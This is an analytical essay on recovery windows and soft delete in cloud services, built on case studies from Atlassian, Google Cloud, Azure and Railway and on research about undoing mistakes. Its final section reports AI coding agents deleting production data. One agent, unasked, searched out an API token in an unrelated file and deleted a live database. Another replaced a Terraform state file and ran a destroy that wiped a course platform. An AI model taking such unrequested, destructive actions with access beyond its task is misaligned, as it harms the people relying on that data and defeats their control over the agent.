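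Staff ran the script in permanent mode. They used "the wrong execution mode and the wrong list of IDs", according to a statement by Viswanath reproduced in iTnews' *Atlassian blames outage on miscommunication and "faulty script"*.

Either mistake alone would have done much less harm. With the right list, permanent mode would have deleted an app that Atlassian wanted to remove anyway. If Atlassian had used the wrong list in recoverable mode, the sites would probably still have gone offline and customers would have complained just as quickly, but at 08:53 Atlassian would have had to unmark 883 sites rather than rebuild them.

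A window of a few hours would have been long enough for Atlassian to notice the mistake, but it might not have been long enough to finish undoing it, because Atlassian had never built a way to recover hundreds of sites together. A window of a day or two would have been safer.

The recoverable mode failed to protect the sites because whoever ran the script could choose permanent deletion instead. The force-delete option in AWS Secrets Manager creates the same weakness. Atlassian had a good reason to keep a permanent mode, but the same script offered both modes for apps and for entire customer sites.

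### Two weeks of restoration

Atlassian kept backups for 30 days and could use them to restore any single database to a chosen point in time. Even so, it restored the first customers' sites only on 8 April and the last on 18 April.

Recovery was difficult mainly because each database holds data from many customers. Those whose sites had survived were still using it, so Atlassian couldn't restore the whole database to its state on the morning of 5 April. Staff had to extract the deleted customers' data from the backups and add it to a running system. Atlassian had procedures for restoring a single site, or for moving all customers to a new environment after a disaster, but it had not automated anything in between.

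At first, staff created a new site to replace each deleted one. Each new site had new IDs, but records throughout Atlassian's systems and in other companies' apps still used the old ones, so someone had to match them up. Atlassian worked out that this would take three weeks and, on 9 April, proposed re-creating the deleted records under their old IDs. That removed more than half of the steps and let teams do many of the others in parallel.

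| | New sites with new IDs | Deleted records re-created with old IDs |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | About 70 | Over 30 |
| Time once running | About 48 hours for a batch | About 12 hours for a site |
| Period of use | 5–14 April | 14–17 April |
| Sites restored | 112 | 771 |
| Share of affected users | 53% | About 47% |

The second method is close to what soft delete provides from the start, since a soft-deleted site would have kept its IDs and its connections to everything else. Atlassian more or less had to build an undelete function during the outage, which is a strong argument for having a recovery window even when the backups are complete.

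Because of the backups, no customer permanently lost more than the last five minutes of work before the deletion. Staff restored some databases for 57 customers to an earlier point than they intended, but found the mistake in an audit and recovered the missing data. The restoration finished well within the 30 days for which Atlassian kept backups, and even the slower method would have finished in time.

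The script had also deleted the sites' web addresses and the contact details of their administrators. Atlassian's support form required a login and a valid site address, so most affected customers couldn't use it. Atlassian wrote to the billing and technical contacts it had on file, but many were out of date. Staff needed days to assemble a reliable contact list from billing systems, old support tickets and other backups. Atlassian first acknowledged the outage on Twitter early on 7 April, nearly two days after the deletion, and emailed an apology to affected customers the next day.

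### The 14-day delay

Atlassian immediately blocked bulk deletion of sites. It also promised that nobody would be able to delete customer data that had not first been soft-deleted. Staff would try each new deletion on Atlassian's own sites, then on customers' sites in stages, and would test restoration before deleting anything.

Later in 2022, Atlassian reported that it had limited the ability to delete sites to services that needed it, such as its customer support systems. In its next update, it announced "Site Delayed Deletion", which suspends a site and its products for 14 days before deleting them. During that time, users can't open the site, and administrators see a notice in their dashboard and can ask for the site back.

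Like the waiting period for an AWS key, the suspension causes an outage while the mistake can still be undone. If a company uses the site every day, 14 days should be ample time to notice.

The company did introduce the delay. In July 2023, Atlassian (2023) listed delayed deletion of sites and products among its existing protections, and the company's page *Comprehensive data protection* also lists it. Customer complaints are probably better evidence. That same month, Parkinson (2023), in *How do I immediately delete a Jira Cloud instance*, wanted an empty Jira for a migration but couldn't find the immediate deletion option that the instructions described, and Jira kept offering to reactivate the old copy. *Ability to Self-Serve Expedited Delete of Non-Enterprise Cloud Sites*, on the company's issue tracker, is a request for a quick way around the wait.

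Atlassian's *Reset and delete all data from your cloud site*, a help page updated in July 2026, explains how to reactivate a deleted product with all its data within 14 days. This doesn't work if someone followed the immediate deletion process, so it still seems possible to bypass the recovery window. Customers who miss the deadline need their own backup, because Atlassian doesn't use its backups to reverse customers' own deletions.

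All of this concerns deletions by customers, but the 2022 deletion came from an internal script. Of Atlassian's promises, compulsory soft delete matters most if that kind of accident happens again. In its July 2023 e-book, 15 months after the outage, Atlassian was still planning to add it "soon".

### UniSuper's expiry date

In May 2024, Google's systems deleted one of the private clouds used by UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, though neither company had decided to delete it. A private cloud in Google Cloud VMware Engine is a group of servers set aside for one customer's virtual machines.

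Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) traces the deletion to early 2023, when Google staff set up UniSuper's private cloud with an internal tool because its capacity had to go in a particular place. They left one field blank. The system filled it with a fixed one-year term, a default nobody knew about at the time, and set the private cloud to be deleted automatically when the term ended.

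This was in effect a scheduled deletion with a one-year wait, about three times the longest wait Google allows for an encryption key. The wait didn't protect UniSuper, and a five-year wait wouldn't have either, because UniSuper had not asked for the deletion and didn't know about it. The servers ran normally until they were deleted, so there was no failure to investigate.

Google notifies customers before a deletion they have requested. It did not notify UniSuper because the blank field, rather than a request, triggered the deletion. This is backwards, since customers who request a deletion already know about it.

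Google had also replaced the internal tool with an automated process in the last quarter of 2023, months before the deletion. This prevented staff from repeating the mistake but left UniSuper's end date in place. After the outage, Google corrected the behavior that set such deletions and manually reviewed every private cloud on the service for others at risk. Routinely sending owners a list of everything due for deletion in the next month would presumably have revealed UniSuper's scheduled deletion.

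If Google had switched the private cloud off at the end of the term and kept it intact for a recovery window of seven days, UniSuper would still have had a sudden outage, but the two companies could have ended it by switching the servers back on. Instead, their staff worked around the clock for several days to recover the private cloud, its network and security settings, the applications and the data. Notice a month beforehand would have been better still, because it could have prevented the outage.

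UniSuper's backups survived because they were in Google Cloud Storage, outside the private cloud. Google Cloud says that these backups, along with backup software from another company, sped up the recovery. The backups were in the same region as the deleted servers, so they might not have survived a regional disaster. The deleted servers apparently spanned two zones, which would have helped if one zone had failed but didn't protect against this deletion.

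Google says it had never had an incident like this before, and the deletion affected one customer, so this case isn't evidence that Google often deletes systems without notice. The company usually combines soft delete, advance notice and human approval. Those safeguards may work well where they apply, but they didn't apply to this deletion.

### The cleanup job in Brazil

Azure DevOps is a Microsoft service that software teams use to store code and plan their work. Its engineers regularly take snapshots of the production databases to investigate problems or test improvements. A background job deletes old snapshots every day, and on 24 May 2023 it deleted a database server in the Brazil South region, along with 17 production databases.

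Microsoft engineering manager Eric Mattingly explained the cause in a post-mortem that Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft Azure outage in Brazil caused by typo* quotes. His team was replacing outdated programming libraries, which meant swapping API calls in many places. In the cleanup job, someone replaced the call that deletes a database with one that deletes the server hosting it. The mistake was hard to see among many mechanical changes.

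Microsoft ran the new version internally first and had no trouble. The faulty line ran only when the job found a snapshot old enough to delete. Presumably there wasn't one in the internal environment, but there was one in Brazil. Atlassian's trial had also passed because it never reached the faulty part.

Microsoft knew about the problem within 20 minutes, and customers lost no data, but the outage lasted from 12:10 to 22:31 UTC, according to TechRadar's *Major Microsoft Azure outage was caused by a simple typo*. Techzine reported that customers of Azure's database service, including the Azure DevOps team, couldn't restore a deleted server themselves. The team had to find an engineer from the database service, who needed about an hour to bring the server back. Some of the databases also had an older kind of backup, and copying those backups from one region to another added several hours.

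The service stayed down even as the databases came back, because processes on the web servers kept restarting. After each restart, the server spent about 90 minutes on a warm-up task and failed its health checks during that time. One or two servers at a time finished warming up, received all the customer traffic and became overloaded. Microsoft then blocked all traffic until every server was ready, and let users back in gradually.

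A soft delete that returned the server and its 17 databases intact would have saved the hour of waiting and the hours of copying. It might not have prevented the web server trouble, which might have followed any interruption to the databases. In the formula N + A < W, A is usually the time to get the data back, but customers also have to wait for the application to work again.

Azure already offered resource locks, and one on the server would have worked better here because the databases would have kept running. WinBuzzer's *Major Microsoft Azure Outage in Brazil Caused by Typo* (2023) lists locks among Microsoft's remedies, along with a new test for the cleanup job and separate servers for the snapshots.

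The locks may be practical only if the snapshots are kept on separate servers. A lock covers everything inside the locked resource, so a lock on the production server would presumably have stopped the job from deleting old snapshots there. With the snapshots elsewhere, Microsoft can lock the production server and still delete old snapshots every day.

### Restoring a deleted Azure SQL server

In Azure's SQL database service, a "server" is a logical container for databases, and deleting it deletes everything inside. In the December post *Learning from Expertise #5*, the Microsoft support engineer Mahmoud (2021) warned customers that Microsoft did not officially support restoring a deleted server and could only try its best. Mahmoud described such deletions as a common result of using automation tools like Terraform. He advised customers to lock important resources, and not to reuse a deleted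 server's name if they wanted that server back.

Four years later, customers still depended on Microsoft's staff. In *Deleted SQL instance recovery help*, Olive (2025) described deleting a server by accident. Azure refused to create another server with the same name because the first was "soft deleted", but Olive couldn't restore it or open a support ticket. From the customer's side, this was closer to lazy deletion than to soft delete. Microsoft staff restored the server after Olive asked for help on a public forum.

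Microsoft began a public preview of soft delete for Azure SQL logical servers in mid-March 2026, according to Devicebase's *Public Preview* (2026). Customers can now choose a window of one to seven days and restore a deleted server themselves. Microsoft's *Restore a deleted logical server in Azure SQL Database (preview)* (2026) specifies that servers more than two years old automatically have a seven-day window. The feature is off for newer servers until someone turns it on. Microsoft's list of Azure SQL releases up to August 2026 doesn't show a full release of soft delete.

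Azure now offers the missing recovery window, but the default is fairly weak. A company that moved its systems to new servers last year has no protection unless it has found the setting and turned it on.

A restored server returns with its old name and configuration, but the customer still has to restore the databases. Azure deletes the server's managed identities, the accounts it uses to reach other services, and customers who use their own encryption keys have to set these up again. If this feature had existed in 2023, the Azure DevOps team could have restored the server without waiting for another team, but it would probably still have spent hours on the 17 databases.

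Nobody can purge a soft-deleted server directly. To destroy it early, someone has to restore it, set the recovery window to zero and delete it again. A cleanup job with a typo won't do that by accident, but a caller with the right role can do it deliberately in three commands.

### Conditions for a useful window

These accidents suggest three conditions that a recovery window has to meet, and its length in days isn't one of them.

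The first is that the window covers every path by which a person or program can delete the data. These paths include the customer's delete button, scripts that staff run, support teams' tools, expiry dates and cleanup jobs. Atlassian's everyday deletions were recoverable, but its compliance deletions were not. Google's usual precautions didn't apply to an end date that the customer had never set.

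Deletion for legal reasons is the hardest kind to protect with a recovery window, because its purpose is to remove data permanently. It can also remove the wrong data. In 2012, a privacy-related deletion process at Google Music removed tracks that users still wanted. One compromise is to allow permanent deletion only for items that have been soft-deleted for at least a day. This rule would have stopped Atlassian's script from deleting any live sites, and a day's delay is unlikely to be a problem under the GDPR. Atlassian's decision to let fewer services delete sites also makes sense, because a few deletion paths are easier to protect than many.

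The second condition is that somebody who can reverse the deletion learns of it before the purge. An outage can be enough warning. Atlassian got its first ticket in eight minutes, and Microsoft knew of its mistake within 20. UniSuper had no such warning before the deletion, so the provider also has to notify the owner, including when a default or an automatic rule started the deletion.

The owner's contact details also have to be stored where the deletion can't reach them. Atlassian now has a way to recover them separately and has changed its emergency contact form so that customers can use it without logging in.

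The third condition is that both the parent resource and its parts have a recovery window. Atlassian meant to delete an app but deleted the site that contained it, and Microsoft meant to delete a snapshot but deleted the server. Such mistakes are easy to make when the parent and the part have similar IDs or almost identical API calls.

Recovering a deleted resource may also depend on the resource that contained it. In Azure's SQL service, customers restore a deleted database from the page of the server that held it. Olive created a new server but couldn't find the old databases there, and could restore them only after Microsoft had brought back the original server. The soft delete preview for Cosmos DB avoids this problem by covering the account as well as its databases and containers. According to Microsoft, the default window is one day. That would have been long enough for Atlassian to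 notice its mistake, but probably not for a team that deletes the wrong account just before a weekend.

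## What has been measured about recovery from deletion

The accidents at Atlassian, UniSuper and Azure DevOps became public because customers lost service. An engineer who deletes a bucket by mistake and restores it ten minutes later has no reason to publish a report, so published accidents are a poor way to judge how often recovery windows save data. A few studies of recovery provide better evidence, though most measured something slightly different.

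### Google's 19 recoveries

Google studied 19 of its own data recovery efforts and reported that the most common losses visible to users came from software bugs that deleted data or broke the references between pieces of data. In a photo service, for instance, a broken reference might leave a picture in an album's list with no link to the image file. The hardest losses to repair were the slow ones mentioned earlier, which people discovered only weeks or months later.

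The study is more useful for ranking causes than for judging recovery windows. It covers cases where engineers had to recover data, so it probably leaves out users who restored a message from the trash themselves. Google doesn't say how many of the 19 recoveries used soft delete.

Google says that soft delete "has proven to be an effective defense" against accidental deletion. Its main example is Blobstore, a storage service that soft-deletes files by default, which saved teams from much worse losses on "multiple occasions". Google's engineers were in a good position to judge, but they don't give a success rate, and "effective" could mean 60% or 99%.

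Google describes two recoveries in detail in the same chapter, one for Gmail and one for Google Music, and both relied on tape. In February 2011, Gmail lost a significant amount of user data that its internal safeguards couldn't recover. Google restored the accounts from tape and recovered over 99% of the data before its estimated completion time. These two cases are weak evidence against soft delete, because quick undeletes are probably less likely to be written up in detail.

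### Google Music's missing tracks

When users deleted tracks from Google Music, which stored people's music collections online, automated jobs removed the tracks' metadata and then the audio. Google redesigned these jobs to handle the service's growth, and the new version first ran on 6 February 2012.

On 6 March, a user reported that the service was skipping tracks that had played normally. The next day, an engineer found that the deletion jobs had removed a reference to the audio. By 8 March, a hurried count showed that about 600,000 tracks belonging to 21,000 users were affected.

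The jobs ran in stages, and later stages depended on earlier ones having finished. As the service grew, the earlier stages took longer, so a later stage sometimes used outdated information and deleted the wrong tracks. Most tracks were unaffected, which may be why nobody noticed for a month.

| Deleted tracks | Number | How Google recovered them |
|---|---|---|
| Already on tape | 436,223, or about 73% | From tape, by 13 March |
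| Not yet on tape, bought or promotional | Most of the other 161,000 | From the store's own copies |
| Not yet on tape, uploaded by users | A small part of the 161,000 | By having users' own software upload them again, over more than a week |

Google describes the recovery as complete but doesn't say how many of the users' uploads came back. Anyone who no longer had the original file presumably lost it.

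The tape recovery alone took almost a week. Trucks brought more than 5,000 tapes from storage, but the vendor left 1,862 of them out of the first delivery, and 17 were faulty. The staff had practiced with a new recovery tool in a disaster exercise only weeks earlier, so a less prepared company would probably have taken longer.

Only a long recovery window would have helped. The first user report came 29 days after the first faulty run. If the audio had been deleted on the day of that run, a 30-day window would have closed on 7 March, a day before Google knew which tracks were missing. A 60-day window would have left enough time and would also have kept the tracks that were too new to be on tape.

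Google redesigned the deletion jobs and added monitoring to detect mass deletions sooner. Google suggests an alarm for when the total deletion rate across all users becomes extreme, such as ten times its 95th percentile. Google doesn't say how many tracks the jobs normally deleted, so it is unclear whether this alarm would have caught the Google Music bug.

### Undo for system operators

*Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) describes an email server that lets administrators reverse almost any mistake. The administrator first rewinds the whole server, including its operating system, to a snapshot from before the mistake, and then repairs whatever caused the problem. Finally, the system replays everything users have done since the snapshot.

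To make the replay possible, a separate program between the users and the server logs each request. It records what the user asked for rather than what the server did, because the server may have handled the request wrongly.

Suppose an administrator installs a spam filter that deletes good messages at 09:00 and discovers the problem at 15:00. Restoring a backup from 09:00 would lose six hours of mail. With undo, the administrator rewinds to 09:00, fixes the filter and replays the six hours of deliveries through it.

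The replay's results can differ from what users have already seen. If someone has read a message that the repaired filter now blocks, the message disappears. The system checks for such differences and sends the user an explanation. It can't recall mail already sent to other servers.

Brown and Patterson tested the system with simulated traffic from 10,000 users. The system added between 62 and 484 milliseconds to typical email sessions, which few people would notice. Corrected for a bug that had more than doubled its size, the log took up 0.45 GB a day for every 1,000 users, so a 120 GB disk could hold about three weeks of history for all 10,000.

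Rewinding took about ten minutes, but replay was much slower with 10,000 users. The system replayed their requests only 1.3 times as fast as they had originally arrived at peak load, so the six hours of mail in the example would take more than four and a half hours to replay, and new mail would keep arriving during that time. With 500 users, replay ran 29 times as fast as the requests had arrived, so the same six hours of mail would take about 12 minutes.

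The researchers then tested undo with people. *Undo* (Brown, 2003) describes a survey of 68 email administrators, meant to supply realistic problems for the trials. Configuration and deployment dominated the answers, and deletion didn't have its own category. The researchers planned to compare recovery with and without undo in randomized trials, with each participant playing an administrator who repairs a documented problem left by the previous shift.

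Brown's *Coping with Human Error* summarizes the user studies from his doctoral thesis, in which undo made recovery easier and participants lost significantly less user data with undo than with methods such as ordinary backups. Ding's *Recovery-Oriented Computing*, a student's review of this research, describes 12 student participants and seven cases. In every case, fewer messages were mishandled when undo was available. *Experience with Evaluating Human-Assisted Recovery Processes*, by Brown, Chung and Kakes, also reports benefits, along with areas where the tool "could use improvement".

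This is fairly good evidence that undo works better than backups once somebody knows what has gone wrong. But if the trials followed the plan, participants started with a description of the problem, so the results leave out the time it takes to notice a mistake. Experienced administrators might also have managed better with backups than the students did.

### Mistakes people notice at once

Brown cites a finding from psychology that people can detect 70 to 86% of their errors immediately after making them. If that were true of deletions in the cloud, a window of a few minutes would be enough for most mistakes, and a longer window would matter only for the rest. The earlier comparison of windows used an invented mean of five days to notice a mistake, which would then be too long for most mistakes and perhaps too short for the others.

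The finding probably applies best to someone who types the wrong name and notices a second later. It doesn't apply to a bug like Google Music's, because nobody was watching each deletion.

Brown's example of a useful delay is an email program that holds outgoing messages for several minutes. He warns that delaying commands can confuse an administrator who needs to see their effect immediately. Soft delete largely avoids this problem because its effect is visible at once.

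Experiments like these can also give a failure rate because researchers count the successes as well as the failures. Brown asked five trained people to replace a failed disk in a storage system, following printed instructions. On the Linux system, they destroyed data in 3 of 31 attempts, or about 10%. Even if the attempts were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 26%.

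In *Human-Aware Computer System Design*, Bianchini, Martin and colleagues observed 21 volunteers running an online auction service and recorded 42 mistakes. A prototype that tested changes before they reached customers could catch 66% of them. The mistakes were mainly things like wrong settings and misdiagnosed faults, so this figure doesn't measure how well recovery windows work.

### Surveys and incident studies

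When Google Cloud explained why it had turned on soft delete for every storage bucket, it said that accidental and malicious deletions were the top data protection concerns in its customer surveys. It gave no percentages, and customers' concern doesn't measure how often these deletions happen. People may worry about deletion because it is catastrophic rather than because it is frequent.

Google also has a commercial interest in soft delete, because it charges for soft-deleted data at the normal storage price. In its example, a customer who deletes 100,000 GB over a year pays about $460 for the seven-day window, which adds roughly 2% to the storage bill. That seems cheap for the protection, but the feature is on by default and brings Google extra revenue across all customers.

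Bianchini and colleagues, who had less of a commercial stake, surveyed 51 database administrators. Administrators' mistakes caused or contributed to about 80% of the problems reported, and only 16% of respondents tested their actions on an exact copy of the live system. These results support having some way to undo mistakes, but they don't measure how well any particular method works. *Joint evaluation of recovery and performance of a COTS DBMS* (Vieira and Madeira, 2004) describes the effectiveness of databases' recovery mechanisms as difficult to characterize.

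Recent collections of cloud incidents are much larger, but they weren't designed to study deletion. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) contains 950 incident reports, 429 from Atlassian and the rest from Google Cloud, GitHub, Azure and Google Workspace. Its failure categories include configuration errors, software bugs and cascading failures. A script that deletes the wrong databases could fall under any of these, so counting incidents by category wouldn't give the number of deletions.

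Studies of severe incidents may miss deletions that were quickly reversed. For its detailed analysis, *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) used only high-severity incidents with a detailed account of the root cause. If an engineer deletes a live database and uses a recovery window to restore it within minutes, the incident may never be rated as severe and so would not be included.

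### The missing denominator

Calculating the success rate of recovery requires the total number of mistaken deletions. Published accidents mostly involve recoveries that failed, or that succeeded but took long enough for customers to notice. Providers' praise for soft delete is based largely on successful recoveries they haven't published.

Suppose customers of two providers each make 1,000 mistaken deletions in a year, with these invented results:

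| | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed within the recovery window | 950 | 100 |
| Data lost | 50 | 900 |
| Losses that reach the news | 5 | 5 |
| Success rate | 95% | 10% |

Suppose the public sees five disasters at each of two providers, and each provider can truthfully say that its recovery window has saved customers' data many times. Outsiders could not tell from this which provider has the better system.

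Published counts of incidents involving AI agents have the same gap. A rising count might mean that agents make more mistakes, that more people use them, or that journalists have become more interested.

### Data that would give a rate

Providers probably already have some of the necessary data. Google Cloud charges customers for one operation per restored file, so its billing system must record restores in some form. The raw total would be misleading, because a customer may restore a million files after a single bad script, or restore one file just to test the feature. The provider would need to group restores by incident and exclude the tests.

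Server logs can help find mistakes that users haven't reported. *Changes to delete behaviour with conversations*, from the email provider Fastmail, describes a problem in which deleting an email conversation from the inbox could also delete its messages in other folders. Fastmail logs every time a message is created or deleted, so it wrote a tool to search those logs for affected mail instead of leaving users to look for it. A storage provider could similarly look for programs that keep requesting a deleted file, although some of those requests would come from old software that nobody needs.

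The time between each deletion and its restore would be even more useful. Suppose customers with 90-day windows reverse 1,000 mistaken deletions, 800 of them in the first week and 200 later. If other customers notice mistakes at the same speed, a seven-day window would miss more than a fifth of their mistakes, because the data leaves out those discovered after 90 days. However, customers who pay for longer windows may have data that they check less often, so they may notice mistakes later than other customers do.

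Google could also compare requests for help with lost files before and after March 2024, when it turned on soft delete for all existing buckets at once. A sharp fall in requests per million buckets would be good evidence that the recovery window saves data. The evidence would be stronger if requests about deleted data in products without soft delete stayed level over the same period.

Failures to recover data are harder to count than restores, because a customer who discovers a deletion after the purge may know that support can't help and never ask. To count these failures, providers would have to survey a random sample of all customers about deletions they couldn't reverse.

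*PrecogUI* (2026), a paper on AI agents that operate software through its screens, reports recovery in a way that studies of deletion could follow. It gives both how often its agent needed to recover (12.4 to 18.6% of test runs) and how often the agent then resumed successfully (69.7 to 73.1% of those runs), so readers can see what each percentage is a share of. The figures themselves can't be applied to deletion because the tests involved only reversible tasks.

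Small technical tests can reveal a broken undo before anyone relies on it, but they can't measure whether anyone will notice a mistake in time to undo it. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) tested actions that AI agents commonly take, including saving changes in Git, a tool that tracks versions of code. Undoing an ordinary saved change worked in both tests. Using the same undo while Git was combining two versions lost the record of that merge both times.

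A company can measure how often its staff recover deleted files in time by deleting some on purpose. It might remove 40 harmless but regularly used files at random times over a year, keep separate copies, and tell nobody except the person running the test. If staff find and restore 30 of them within seven days, the success rate for that kind of file is 75%, and the company can start improving its alarms by looking at the ten they missed.

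## When AI agents deleted cloud resources

Most of what is known about deletions by AI agents comes from public accounts by people who lost data. A few of these accounts are detailed enough to show how the safeguards described so far affected an agent's request.

The best comparison comes from Railway, which hosts applications and databases. In April 2026, two customers each lost a live database to the same API call, eleven days apart. A customer reported making the first call, and an AI agent made the second.

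### Railway's dashboard and API

Railway keeps a database's files on a virtual disk, which it calls a volume. In March 2025, Railway (2025) announced a "hold window" for deleted projects because customers kept asking for projects they had deleted by mistake. By April 2026, volumes also had a 48-hour recovery window, but only if someone deleted them in the dashboard. Railway queued these volumes for deletion and emailed a link for restoring them. If the request came through the API, Railway deleted the volume immediately and sent no link.

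On 13 April, a Railway customer's database wouldn't start because two volumes were attached at the same location. To fix this, the customer deleted one with the API's *volumeDelete* call, but chose the one that held the live data. antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgress volume lost*, asked Railway for any copy from before 20:40 UTC that day. An employee replied that the API deletes volumes permanently and that the 48-hour recovery window covered only deletions made in the dashboard.

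Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* warned that the call would permanently delete the volume and all its data. But the warning wouldn't have helped this customer much, because they meant to delete a volume permanently and were wrong only about which one. The dashboard's recovery window would probably have saved the data, since the customer seems to have noticed the mistake quickly.

### The PocketOS deletion

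PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* how an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database.

The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it encountered a credential mismatch. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, which nobody had asked it to do. It searched for an API token that would let it do so and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains and didn't know it could also delete volumes. The volume held the live database, and by Crane's account, the deletion took nine seconds.

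Reports disagree about the date of the deletion. Crane posted on Saturday 25 April 2026 that it had happened the previous afternoon, Friday 24 April. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page gives the same date. ABC News implies it happened on Saturday by calling Sunday the day after the incident, probably because its reporter counted from Crane's post.

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This reply, which Crane presents as a confession, is weak evidence of why the agent deleted the volume, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation afterward whether or not it matches what led to the action.

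### Two accounts of the backups

Crane believed the backups had been deleted with the volume, and the newest copy PocketOS could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers were arriving to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway gives a different account of the backups. Abdelwahab, writing for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the API call set off a cascade that made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Railway also keeps its own off-site "disaster backups", whether or not a customer has set up any. Neither Abdelwahab nor Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, says which kind of copy staff used to restore PocketOS.

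Crane's conclusion was reasonable, though too pessimistic. Railway's *Backups* help page still warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. A customer who reads that and then sees an empty backup list has no reason to think a copy exists.

The accounts also differ on how long the recovery took. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Cooper told ABC News staff restored the data 30 minutes after connecting with Crane, and that Crane confirmed this. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* says it took two days. Both figures can be right, because the first counts from when Cooper got involved and the second from the deletion. Crane says he alerted Cooper publicly within ten minutes of the deletion, but more than 30 hours later Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was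 possible.

PocketOS apparently got all its data back eventually (Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) covers the recovery). The data survived through something closer to lazy deletion than to a recovery window, since only the provider could see or restore the copy.

If Railway keeps disaster backups for everyone, it should also have had one of the volume that a customer deleted by mistake on 13 April, yet an employee said that loss was permanent. Perhaps the backups didn't cover that volume, or support staff couldn't use them for an ordinary request. Crane's case may have got more attention because Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views by the end of the month.

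### Tokens and other safeguards

Crane complained that every Railway token was "effectively root", with no way to limit it to certain operations or environments. Abdelwahab replied that customers could limit a token to a workspace, a project or a single environment within it. PocketOS's token covered the whole account, which Abdelwahab admitted was the easiest kind to create by accident.

A token limited to staging would presumably have prevented this deletion. But Crane needed a token for managing domains, and if those domains belonged to the live service, a token limited to the live environment might still have deleted the volume. Crane is right that the limits Abdelwahab lists for ordinary tokens restrict where a token works rather than what it can do there.

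The 48-hour window would almost certainly have changed the outcome. Crane knew about the deletion within minutes, so he could have restored the volume on Friday afternoon, and the rental companies would have had their records on Saturday.

A deletion protection flag would have made the agent's first deletion attempt fail. It might not have stopped a second attempt, because the agent had already responded to one obstacle by looking for a token in an unrelated file. If that token could also switch off the flag, the flag would have prevented the deletion only if the agent chose to leave it on.

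A retention lock would have helped only if it covered backups stored apart from the volume. Railway's API has a call to lock a backup, but its stated purpose is to prevent the backup from expiring. If wiping a volume deletes all its backups, a locked one would presumably be deleted too.

### Why the gap mattered more for agents

Railway had put its recovery window where people usually delete things. Agents mostly work through the API and command-line tools, which had no recovery window, even though agents were the callers most likely to misunderstand what they were deleting. Abdelwahab explains that deployment scripts had long relied on the API to carry out requests immediately.

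Abdelwahab also argues that agents move faster than people, that their interpretation of a task can drift, and that they often misunderstand what "production" and "staging" mean. Speed seems the least important of these. The customer's call on 13 April took effect just as quickly, and a slower agent would have destroyed the same volume.

Nobody at PocketOS knew that a deletion was coming. Someone who deletes a volume can connect the deletion with whatever breaks next, but when an agent deletes one during unrelated work, the account's owner may not find out until the service fails. The restoration email is therefore more useful after an agent's deletion than after a person's, although Railway sent it only for deletions made in the dashboard.

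The evidence is mixed for Abdelwahab's further claim that people stop and ask for help after a mistake while agents tend to keep going. In a July 2026 case described below, the agent stopped and reported the damage itself.

Ordinary scripts had already caused similar trouble on Railway. In *Help! prod project accidentally deleted*, aqlong describes a staging program that cleared out leftover projects and shared a token with the live system. It deleted the live project because the staging database didn't list it as active. This was the second deletion that day, after a restore in the morning. The lack of a recovery window for API deletions therefore affected scripts as well as agents, though agents probably make the problem more common by using the API for people who would otherwise have used the dashboard.

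### The window after April

Railway changed the rule within days. Abdelwahab announced that "all deletes" would be recoverable for 48 hours and that Railway would delay the deletion of backups. Railway's *Changelog #0288* refers more specifically to volume deletions through the API, and gives an agent's deletion of a live database as the reason for the change.

In *Accidentally deleted production project + Postgres*, whoszsubham (2026) reported on 18 June using Railway's command-line tool to remove some empty duplicate projects and losing a live one along with them. The live project's volume held records for merchants on Shopify, an online shop platform. Railway replied that deletions through the command line or the API were still immediate and permanent, and that only deletions through the dashboard had the 48-hour window.

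That contradicts the announcement. The likely explanations are that Railway changed the call that deletes a volume but not the one that deletes a whole project with its volumes, or that the reply was wrong and described the old rule. The first fits better because the volume was already marked as deleted. It would also be more worrying, because an agent could delete a whole project, much as Atlassian's script deleted whole sites, and bypass the protection on its volumes.

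| | 13 April 2026 | 24 April 2026 | 18 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caller | Customer | AI agent | Customer |
| Intended to | Remove one of two conflicting volumes | Fix a credential problem in staging | Remove empty duplicate projects |
| Deleted | The live volume, through the API | The live volume, through the API | A live project, through the command line |
| Railway's answer | Permanent | Recovered after about two days | Usually not recoverable, but staff would check |

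A 48-hour window can also close over a weekend. In *Need to restore a deleted project with production data*, a customer asked Railway to restore a project after the window had closed. An employee replied that Railway permanently removes projects and their volumes after 48 hours and keeps no snapshots beyond that.

A restore can go wrong even within the recovery window. *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* describes a customer who accidentally deleted a development database's volume. The reattach command had no option to choose the service, so it attached the volume to the wrong one, and the customer never recovered the data.

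### DataTalks.Club's missing state file

The other well-documented recovery involved AWS. Alexey Grigorev (2026) describes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS* how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, destroyed the DataTalks.Club course platform, which held two and a half years of students' homework, projects and scores.

Grigorev was moving another website to AWS. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, he added it to the Terraform files that already managed the course platform. On the evening of 26 February 2026, he let the agent run Terraform from a new computer and forgot that the state file was still on the old one. Without the state file, Terraform treated everything as missing and began to rebuild it.

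Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the run, but some duplicates already existed. He told the agent to find and delete only those. While it worked, he copied the old Terraform folder from his previous computer so the agent could compare the two.

The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform. It then proposed *terraform destroy*, which deletes everything in the state file, on the grounds that this would be cleaner than deleting resources one at a time. The command deleted the database, the network, the load balancers and the servers.

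| Step | Grigorev's part | The agent's part |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing one Terraform setup | Insisted on it to save money | Advised against it, then did it |
| Building without the state file | Let the agent plan and apply, then stopped it | Ran both commands |
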